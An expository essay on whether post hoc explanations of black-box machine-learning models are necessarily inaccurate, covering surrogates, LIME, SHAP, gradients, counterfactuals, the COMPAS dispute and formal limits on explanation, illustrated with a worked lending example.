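# Whether Post Hoc Explanations of Black-Box Models Must Be Inaccurate, and When Approximation Is Legitimate

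## Black-box models and the methods used to explain them

A post hoc explanation describes how a trained machine-learning model behaves, and it comes from a procedure separate from the model. People ask for one when the model is a black box, meaning they cannot follow its workings. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models in decisions about credit, treatment and bail, and someone whose application fails will want to know why. Because the explanation is normally much simpler than the model, it tends to leave things out or get things wrong, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

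Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives two reasons a model can be a black box. The model may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple calculations governed by a huge number of numerical weights, are usually too complicated. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. When a model is complicated but public, outsiders know which variables it uses and can run it on any input. They may be unable to run a secret model at all, and every method described below requires at least the ability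 to run the model.

An interpretable model has a form that its users can read directly. For example, Rudin discusses a short rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Another example is the points score, common in medicine, in which each feature adds or subtracts a whole number. But a model with a simple form can still be hard to read. A linear model just multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, yet most readers can't follow one with several hundred features.

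Post hoc explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs, and a local explanation covers its behaviour on one input or on inputs close to it. A risk officer vetting a credit model before launch wants a global explanation, while an applicant asking why she was refused wants a local one. The two can differ because a feature that matters a lot across all applicants may not have affected her result.

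### The lending example

A small invented lender makes the methods easier to compare. It asks each applicant three yes/no questions: whether they have a steady income, whether they have a clean repayment record, and whether they own a home. Income and record together earn 3 points, but either one without the other earns nothing. Owning a home earns 2 points. The lender approves anyone with 3 points or more. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no,

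score = 3 × income × record + 2 × home

and there are only eight possible applicants.

| Steady income | Clean record | Owns home | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | decline |
| yes | no | no | 0 | decline |
| no | yes | no | 0 | decline |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 2 | decline |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | decline |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | decline |
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | approve |

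Anyone shown the formula can read it, so this model is a black box only to applicants from whom the lender hides it. We can therefore check each explanation against the true rule. In the table, owning a home changes the score but never the decision. The two points for owning a home are too few for approval on their own, and an applicant who has both the income and the record does not need them.

### Surrogate models, global and local

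A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a black box. To build a global one, an analyst runs the black box on a large set of inputs and fits the simple model to its outputs rather than to real-world outcomes. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, did this with decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes/no tests. They estimated from the training data what typical inputs look like. Then, each time the tree needed a new branch, they generated new inputs that would reach that branch, ran the black box on them, and chose the test that best separated its outputs.

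A surrogate is usually judged by prediction agreement, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the black box. Bastani and colleagues mostly used a related score, F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect match. On prostate cancer data, their tree scored 0.900 against the black box, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote). The forest scored 0.749 against the patients' real outcomes. A surrogate can therefore be a good copy of a mediocre model, and its agreement score does not measure whether the model is right.

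Some surrogates are exact. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer proved in 2020 that any random forest can be compiled into a single decision tree that gives the same output on every input. The tree may be too large to read.

For the lender, an ordinary least-squares fit of a linear model, with all eight applicants counting equally, gives

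score = −0.75 + 1.5 × income + 1.5 × record + 2 × home.

In the order of the table, the surrogate's scores are −0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 2.25, 1.25, 2.75, 2.75 and 4.25. Each is off by 0.75 points, but with the same threshold of 3, the surrogate still matches the lender's decision on 7 of the 8 applicants. The exception is the applicant with income and record but no home, whom the lender approves with exactly 3 points and the surrogate rejects with 2.25.

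A linear model that fits a classifier poorly overall may still fit it well in a small region. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates this with a toy classifier whose winding boundary no straight line can follow as a whole, although a line fits well in a suitably chosen small region. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain a single output of any classifier.

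LIME begins by breaking the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then perturbs the input, producing variants in which some randomly chosen parts are missing (for an image, greyed out), and runs the black box on each variant. Variants that resemble the original get a large weight and distant ones a small weight, according to the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Finally LIME fits a linear model g to the black box f by minimising

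Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the variants z, with a cap on how many parts may appear in g. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier looked trustworthy because it was right on 94% of held-out test posts, but LIME's explanation, though only approximate, exposed a real fault. It traced the predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

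For the lender's applicant with all three features, if the neighbourhood is narrow enough, the fit depends almost entirely on her and on the three applicants who differ from her in one answer. The local surrogate then approaches −3 + 3 × income + 3 × record + 2 × home. This formula gives exactly how many points she would lose without any one feature, but it scores the two applicants who have neither income nor record 3 points too low. With a threshold of 3, it also reproduces all eight of the lender's decisions, one more than the global surrogate, although it was not fitted for that purpose.

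### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's coefficients are a feature attribution: an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Another way to arrive at such numbers comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among players who contributed unequally, and the same arithmetic divides a model's output among its features. Begin with every feature absent and add them one at a time in some order, noting how much the output changes as each arrives. Repeat for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average change. In symbols, for M features, the value of feature i is

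φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For the applicant with all three features, suppose an absent feature means a "no". The features can be added in six orders. Income adds nothing when it comes before record and 3 points when it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so income's contribution averages 1.5. Record also gets 1.5, for the same reason. Home always adds 2. The attributions are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, which sum to her score of 5.

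Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea. They showed that LIME and several other techniques all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each feature present. They then proved that, for a given definition of a feature's absence, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The starting value and the feature numbers must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, that feature's number must not fall.

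The contributions depend heavily on what absence means. Few models can run with a feature missing, so a method needs a baseline, a set of reference values that replace the features it treats as absent. In principle, SHAP averages the model's output over the values that the missing features might take, given the ones present, but in practice analysts often assume that the features are independent. If all eight of the lender's applicants are equally common, the average score is 1.75, and the SHAP values for the applicant with all three features are 1.125 for income, 1.125 for record and 1 for home, which add up to the 3.25 points by which her score exceeds the average. Home is now the smallest contribution, although it was the largest when absence meant "no".

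In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) analyze a model that consists only of the product of two features, the same form as the lender's income-and-record term. If both features are zero in the baseline, each gets half the credit. If the baseline already includes the first feature, the second gets all of it. They regard both results as valid because each is based on a different comparison, and they want researchers to report the baseline with the result.

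Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead estimates the values by sampling. It runs the model on a selection of feature sets and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, but with weights that would yield the exact Shapley values if every feature set were included.

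### Gradients and saliency maps

Analysts who have a neural network's weights, and not just its outputs, can compute the gradient of an output, which is the list of its rates of change with respect to each input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did this for image classifiers, measuring how fast the score for a class such as "dog" changes as each pixel changes. They took the size of each rate, kept the largest across the colour channels, and displayed the result as a saliency map, in which a pixel is brighter the more a small change to it would move the score. The method treats the network as linear close to the image. It is very fast because it needs only a single backward pass through the network.

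The lender's features are yes/no answers, but its formula also accepts values in between, so it has a gradient. The gradient is 3 × record for income, 3 × income for record, and 2 for home. For the applicant with all three features, this gives 3, 3 and 2, the same numbers as the narrow LIME fit. For the applicant with none, it gives 0, 0 and 2, because income has no effect without record, and record has none without income.

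Gradients have a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate with a one-variable network. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit, even though the output would have been 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

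attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at x′. In practice 20 to 300 gradient calculations suffice. For the applicant with everything, starting from "no" on all three questions, the slope for income climbs steadily from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. The full result is 1.5, 1.5 and 2 again, in agreement with the Shapley values from the same baseline.

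### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. A rejected loan applicant can learn from it what would have got her the loan, which may matter more to her than how the lender allocates credit. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000.

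To find such statements they leave the trained model f alone and search over inputs, minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real input, x′ the altered one, y′ the desired output and d the distance between the two inputs. They raise λ until the output is close enough to the target. The choice of distance matters a good deal. They recommend adding up the changes after dividing each by the typical spread of that feature, which tends to alter few features and so yields short explanations.

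Wachter and colleagues tested the search on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search at first proposed impossible values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for both black students in their sample changed their race to white and also changed their exam scores, which showed that the network's predictions for those students depended on race.

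For the lender's applicant who has an income and a home but a poor record, the counterfactual is that she would have been approved with a clean record. This is true of the lender's rule, and finding it requires only running the lender's model on a different input, not fitting a second model. But it is incomplete because it doesn't mention income, and without an income she would have been rejected even with a clean record. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

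### The dispute

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box completely, she reasons, it could replace the black box. An explanation that remains separate must therefore misdescribe the model somewhere, and for high-stakes decisions she wants interpretable models instead. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented one post hoc method, acknowledge that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model. Lundberg and Lee, who invented another, define an explanation model as an approximation.

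Defenders of post hoc methods reply that the same standard would also rule out much of science. Physicists explain with idealisations, which are deliberate misrepresentations made for a purpose such as understanding. A student who works out how a block slides down a frictionless plane learns something true about gravity, though no such plane exists. On this view, a surrogate can misrepresent a black box and still teach people how it works, as long as its errors do not matter to their question. The lender's linear surrogate may not meet that condition. It correctly shows that all three features can raise an applicant's score, but it adds 1.5 points for a steady income in every case, while the lender gives applicants with a poor record no points for it.

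## What it means for an explanation to be accurate

The lender's linear surrogate gets seven of the eight decisions right but the points for a steady income wrong. Whether that makes it accurate depends on what someone who offers it as an explanation is claiming. There are four possibilities:

- An output claim: the explanation gives the same outputs as the model. Prediction agreement measures how far this is true.
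- A feature claim: the model uses the features that the explanation names.
- A computation claim: the model combines those features in the way that the explanation describes.
- A world claim: the thing that the model predicts, such as repayment or disease, works in the way that the explanation describes.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Suppose everyone with a clean repayment record among the lender's past applicants had a phone contract, and nobody else did. The rule "approve anyone with a steady income and a phone contract" would match every past decision, although the lender never asks about phones. To show that the rule is wrong, someone would have to run the lender's model on an applicant with a clean record and no phone contract, and the past data include no such applicant.

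The narrow local surrogate uses the right three features and matches all eight decisions, but it misdescribes the computation because it gives income and record separate points and the lender does not. Rudin similarly objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a network's answer, but not what the network does with them. In her example, the maps of one photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same.

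The lender's formula is a completely accurate account of the lender's computation, but it may be a poor account of who repays loans, because the lender could have chosen the points on a hunch.

Claims that a model "uses" a feature are also ambiguous, because they can mean that the feature affects the model's score or that it affects the decision. Home ownership affects the lender's score but never its decision, so an applicant who hears that the lender "uses" home ownership could easily draw the wrong conclusion about why it refused her.

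### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

The best-known dispute over a feature claim concerns COMPAS, the secret risk score that US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and 1 to 4 counts as low. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters used logistic regression on data for 6,172 defendants to estimate how much each of six factors raised or lowered the odds of a score above "low". The factors were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant committed a new offence within the next two years.

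The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.6. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, the regression predicts about an 18% chance of a higher score, compared with about 26% for a black man with the same record. This difference is the source of ProPublica's headline figure that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

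ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that made the findings famous, described this as a test that "isolated the effect of race" and called the software biased against black people. But it also notes that race is not among the 137 questions behind the COMPAS scores. So if COMPAS depends on race, it must do so through answers that are correlated with race, such as those about employment or a parent's imprisonment.

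Rudin, who treats the regression as a surrogate for COMPAS, objects that it cannot show even that. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, and in all her datasets both are correlated with race. A surrogate that includes race can therefore approximate such a model's predictions fairly well and yield the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even if the model does not use race. She would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

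Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to determine how COMPAS uses age. The vendor, Northpointe, had published a formula for its violence score in which age has a fixed weight. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, because those scores belong to people with no criminal history to push them up. They lie on a curve instead, as do the lowest raw general scores, which fall by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, 0.032 a year until about 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

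They then subtracted this age effect from the general score and trained four kinds of model to predict what remained, with and without race. Including race barely improved the predictions. The most accurate method had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. Yet when they repeated ProPublica's regression, race again had a large coefficient. So models with and without race can imitate COMPAS about equally well, and we cannot tell from the imitation alone which features COMPAS uses.

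This supports Rudin's general point better than it supports any conclusion about COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues had no answers to the 22 questions on work, education and drug use that feed the general score, and those answers may well be correlated with race. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. They also criticize ProPublica for assuming that age has a linear effect, but ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands. A weaker form of the criticism still holds. By the reconstruction, a man of 26 has a raw score about 0.7 higher than a man of 44 with the same history, yet the regression puts both in the same band. If black defendants tend to be younger within a band, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of race.

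ProPublica describes its aim differently. According to its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, it used the regression to test whether race was related to high scores among otherwise similar defendants, and found that it was. The choice of factors fits this account. The regression includes later offences, which COMPAS could not have used because they hadn't happened yet, so it makes little sense as a list of what COMPAS uses. As a claim about outputs, the finding doesn't depend on which features produce the gap, but it does depend on whether the regression adjusted well enough for age.

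ProPublica also had evidence that did not depend on a regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scores above "low". In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reply that a difference in average scores is not bias in a test, and that a test should be judged by whether a given score predicts rearrest equally well for both groups. In the same data, 73% of white and 75% of black defendants with high-risk scores were arrested again. This disagreement is about what fairness requires, and knowing exactly which features COMPAS uses would not settle it.

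The facts about COMPAS's inputs remain disputed too. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant (formerly Northpointe) said the risk assessment has six inputs, not 137. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, count up to 26 questions behind the violence score. Both counts could be right if the company treats a scale built from several questions as one input. The company also told Rudin and her coauthors that its published formula was only an informal description, which they take as a sign that the true formula does transform age.

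Researchers who cannot inspect the model can at least avoid relying on a single surrogate. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) considers a class of models that predict COMPAS scores well and calculates the lowest and highest reliance on race within that class. If the lowest figure were high, it would be much better evidence that COMPAS relies on race than one regression coefficient, provided that the class includes models that work as COMPAS does. But the available data do not allow researchers to predict COMPAS scores very accurately. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) reports a typical error of about 2.1 points on the ten-point scale for flexible models fitted to ProPublica's data.

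### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

When researchers can run a model, they can test an explanation by changing the inputs and watching the output. There are many such tests, and they sometimes rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this is to be expected because accuracy can be judged only against a definite claim, and the usual forms of explanation don't include one. For example, a list of important features might mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it.

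In the lender example, two tests can disagree about which explanation is better even when both work properly. Take the applicant with all three features and a score of 5, and suppose that one explanation names income as the important feature and another names home. The comprehensiveness test removes the named feature and scores an explanation higher if the applicant's score drops more. The score falls to 2 without income and to 3 without home, so the income explanation does better. The sufficiency test keeps only the named feature. Income alone gives a score of 0 and home alone gives 2, so the home explanation does better.

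The choice of comparison cases can also reverse which explanation looks more accurate. For this applicant, the gradient gave attributions of 3, 3 and 2, and the Shapley values were 1.5, 1.5 and 2. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 3, 3 and 2, exactly matching the gradient's attributions. Removing all three at once lowers it by 5, which is the sum of the Shapley values, while the gradient's attributions add up to 8.

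Which explanation scores better also depends on how the researcher combines the results. Suppose someone doubles the gradient's numbers to 6, 6 and 4, and the researcher again removes one feature at a time. If she averages the squared errors, the doubled numbers do worse than the Shapley values, at 7.3 against 1.5. If she calculates a correlation instead, the doubled numbers get a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. The Shapley values get −1, the worst possible result, because they rank home above income although removing home matters less.

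Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in a common form and found that they differ in the claim they test, the cases they compare and the way they combine the results. They conclude that researchers should ask which test suits the use of the explanation, and they apply this to credit refusals. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, using an approved applicant as the baseline.

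Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice that lists the two largest contributions names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender has recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

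Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss factors that led to a penalty. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting just one changes nothing, so the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of these notices supports using a baseline applicant close to the approval threshold, but does not settle how to treat joint effects.

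Their analysis explains the disagreement well, but it covers only tests based on outputs. All eight compare the model's score on the original input with its score on altered inputs. Such tests can check whether changing a feature changes the output, but they can't check a computation claim. Suppose a program stores the lender's eight-row table and looks up each applicant's score. It never multiplies income by record, yet every one of these tests would give the same result for it as for the lender's formula. Someone would have to inspect how the scores are computed to tell the two apart.

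### The model and the world

Looking inside a black box would still not show how loans, crimes or diseases work. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024), which offers a framework for telling useful distortions from deceptive ones, separates two questions. The model-model question is how an explanation method represents the black box, and the model-world question is how the black box represents something real, such as the signs of a disease. Explanation methods mainly address the first. For example, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS's general score seems to depend only weakly on criminal history. If they are right, this is a fact about COMPAS, not evidence that criminal history has little to do with reoffending.

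Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics use explanations of models to learn about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine the reasoning behind this. A scientist checks that the model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and that the explanation is faithful to the model. She then concludes that the phenomenon works as the explanation describes. Oh and Jin argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful, because neither check tests how the phenomenon works.

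In a 2021 study, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the markers that show which side of the body is which. The maps were right that the networks relied on these markers, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps did not distinguish a marker from a sign of disease. To do that, the researchers needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

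Testing at new hospitals exposed that fault, but it wouldn't expose every similar fault. Suppose that in every hospital anyone can test, staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that detects positioning and a model that detects disease will then make identical predictions, however many hospitals the researchers add. The models would make different predictions for a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, but the hospitals' ordinary data would include no such patient. Someone would have to alter an image or find a ward where staff position everyone alike. To do either, the researchers must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

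The last case is a model that is right about every possible input. Suppose the phenomenon is the lender itself, and two analysts each have a model that predicts all its scores. The first analyst's model looks up rows in a stored table, while the second's multiplies and adds just as the lender does. Both models are perfectly reliable, and each analyst has a faithful explanation. If both conclude that the lender works as their model does, only the second is right. But she has no better grounds than the first, so on Oh and Jin's view she is right only by luck and does not know how the lender works.

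One reply is that scientists can build causal knowledge into a model so that it can only work the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may be true of the world. But the scientists put that causal knowledge into the model themselves, so they didn't learn it from the explanation. The model may also carry out each step differently from the phenomenon, and then a faithful explanation of what happens within each step would not be true of the world.

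The argument is convincing about mechanisms, but Oh and Jin also apply it to counterfactuals, where it seems too strong. The model with the stored table correctly predicts what would happen to any applicant who lost her income or cleared her record. If a model is right about every input, including deliberately changed ones, a faithful statement of what would change its output is also true of the phenomenon. Researchers rarely have evidence that good for real models, because they mostly test them on cases as they occur, and those cases may never separate a cause from something that always accompanies it.

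Oh and Jin accept a more modest use of explanations, which is to suggest hypotheses about the world. But they would take a hypothesis seriously only with some outside support, such as an established theory, evidence from a system that scientists already understand, or the prospect of an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

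## The argument that post hoc explanations must be wrong

Rudin's claim that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" rests on a four-step argument:

1. If an explanation were completely faithful to what a model computes, it would equal the model.
2. If people could also read it, they could use it instead of the model, which means that the model was interpretable after all.
3. A black box is not interpretable.
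4. Therefore any readable explanation of a black box is unfaithful to it somewhere.

The first step of the argument depends on what counts as an explanation. Rudin means a second model, built to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. Such a model gives an output for every input, so it is wrong for some inputs unless it matches the black box on all of them. This is true of a global surrogate, but not of a counterfactual. "You would have been approved with a clean record" gives no output for any other applicant, so it can be true without reproducing the lender's model.

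The third step is ambiguous, because people may be unable to read a model in its present form even though a short, exact description of its behaviour exists. Suppose someone trains a neural network with a million weights on the lender's past decisions, and it approves exactly the applicants who have a steady income and a clean record. Nobody could tell this from the weights, but one sentence fully describes the network's decisions. Secret models raise the same difficulty, because if the lender published its formula, the formula would be a short and completely faithful explanation.

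Rudin notes in a parenthesis that in such cases the original model would be interpretable. That is a good reason to replace the network with the sentence, but it also implies that the sentence was true of the network. For these models, her argument shows that an explanation can make the black box unnecessary, not that the explanation is wrong.

### How short an exact description can be

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a precise version of the argument using Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function f. Rao proves that if an explanation g is simpler than the model f by more than a fixed constant c, so that K(g) < K(f) − c, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

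The same reasoning shows that a model whose behaviour a short program can reproduce has an equally short explanation with no errors. A large trained model can have a small K, as the million-weight network above does, because K is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model's behaviour. No general procedure can compute K, so for most real networks nobody knows how short an exact description could be. A short program can also be hard to follow, so a low K does not guarantee a readable explanation.

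The theorem guarantees only one error, which might not matter among billions of inputs. Rao derives a much larger error for random functions, whose yes-or-no output for each input is effectively a coin toss. An explanation much shorter than the full table of outputs will almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong. Rao states this even for explanations nearly as long as the table, but that cannot be right, because a program that stored 90% of the outputs and guessed the rest would get only about 5% wrong. The proof's counting argument supports the result for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. In any case, models that predict well do so because their data contain patterns, so they are unlikely to behave like random functions throughout.

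Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related limit with systems that produce text or images in mind. They show that four things cannot hold together: the task is complex, the system performs well, its explanation is short enough to read, and the explanation is completely faithful. To count as completely faithful, an explanation must allow a program to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes. With such an explanation, a program could reconstruct the correct output from the input and a little extra information, and the better the system predicts, the less extra information it would need. Apart from small terms, this gives

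−log Q(y|x) + length of explanation ≥ C(y|x)

where Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives to the correct output y for the input x, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. If C(y|x) is large and the system predicts y well, the explanation has to be long.

This limit does not restrict explanations of the lender's decisions. Each decision is a single yes or no, which a very short program can produce, so C(y|x) is tiny and even a short explanation satisfies the inequality. The limit matters for a system that writes pages of text, but it rules out only a complete account. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

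### Incomplete explanations can be true

An explanation can be incomplete without being false. The lender's linear surrogate is false because it misstates the points for a steady income. The statement "The lender approves anyone with a steady income and a clean record" is exactly true and shorter than the scoring formula, but it is incomplete because it leaves out the points and the question about homes.

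Rudin would reply that the lender should use the rule instead. The lender approves nobody else, so the rule covers every case, and the lender could stop asking about homes. This seems right, unless the lender needs the scores for something else, such as setting interest rates.

But many true statements about a model cover only some cases, so they cannot replace it. Rudin herself describes a model that refuses a loan if any one of a list of conditions holds, such as at least four bad past trades, or a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. The list might contain hundreds of conditions and fill several pages, but a refused applicant needs to see only one condition that applied to her, which Rudin calls "a defining reason" for the refusal.

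She presents this as an advantage of models written as lists of conditions. But the truth of the explanation does not depend on how the model is written. If a neural network refuses everyone with at least four bad trades, having four is a sufficient reason for its refusal too. The list only makes the reason easier to find and to be sure of.

Rudin has even helped develop methods for finding such statements about black boxes. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, search for short rules that hold for every past case they cover. Their methods work with any model and take seconds on credit data from the scoring company FICO. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives an example of such a rule, which covers applicants who have a low score on an external risk estimate and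 use much of their available credit. The model predicted a high risk of default for all 700 past applicants who met both conditions. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, call these rules "summaries rather than explanations", in line with the terms Rudin prefers.

Under either name, the rules are true post hoc statements about a model. But the guarantee covers only past applicants, and the 701st might be an exception. If the 700 were a random sample of people who meet the conditions, an exception rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely, since it would produce no exceptions in 700 cases less than 5% of the time. This estimate is too optimistic, though, because the method chose the rule for having no exceptions in those data. An analyst who can run the model should test the rule on new applicants. Rules without exceptions can also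 be hard to find, so *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) relaxes the requirement.

True but incomplete explanations can still confuse people. Chen and colleagues describe credit score notices in which a customer is praised for using little of her credit but warned that having fewer than five open accounts can make her look risky. They say the two messages seem contradictory. Both could be true of the formula, since she can open an account without borrowing more. But the notices don't show how much each factor counts, so she can't tell whether opening an account would raise her score.

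### Explanations that are exact by construction

Some researchers use logic to find explanations that are true for every possible input. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, surveys this work. Its central idea is a sufficient reason, which he calls an abductive explanation. For a model f and an input v, this is a set S of features such that

for every input x: if x has the same values as v on S, then f(x) = f(v)

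and no feature can leave S without breaking the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could alter the output if they changed while everything else stayed fixed, again with no feature to spare.

The lender's applicant with all three features has one sufficient reason, income and record together. The lender would still approve her without a home, but would refuse her if she had no income or a poor record, so income and record are each a contrastive explanation on their own. The applicant with none of the features has two sufficient reasons, because her lack of income and her lack of a clean record each guarantee a refusal. Her only contrastive explanation is income and record together, since she would have to change both to be approved. Home correctly appears in none of these explanations.

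To find a sufficient reason, a program starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value. It then frees the features one at a time, and each time checks whether any combination of values for the free features would change the output. If so, it fixes the feature it just freed again. The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

Most of the computing time goes into answering the question at each step. For a decision tree, the program only has to check the branches that lead to a different output. According to Marques-Silva, the task is also manageable for monotone models, in which raising a feature can push the output in only one direction. For random forests it is intractable in the worst case, meaning that no known method keeps the running time from growing explosively with the size of the model. Even so, automated solvers can explain many forests efficiently, while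 medium and large neural networks have been much harder. The task is also intractable for rule lists, although they are a standard example of an interpretable model.

These results show that exact explanations are hard to find, not that none exist. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends approximate explanations but accepts that hardness results of this kind formally support Rudin's objection, since they rule out strong guarantees of faithfulness except in restricted cases. That is a fair point about practice, but how long an explanation takes to compute has no bearing on whether it is true.

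Sufficient reasons can also be too long to use. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, point out that people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables, and that exact sufficient reasons often contain more. Researchers therefore also look for smaller sets of features that settle the output with high probability rather than certainty. That probability has to be compared with how often the output occurs overall. Suppose the lender's eight kinds of applicant are equally common and the lender has refused a homeowner. It refuses three of the four kinds of homeowner, so owning a home "settles" the refusal with 75% probability. But the lender refuses 75% of all applicants, so owning a home doesn't help explain her refusal.

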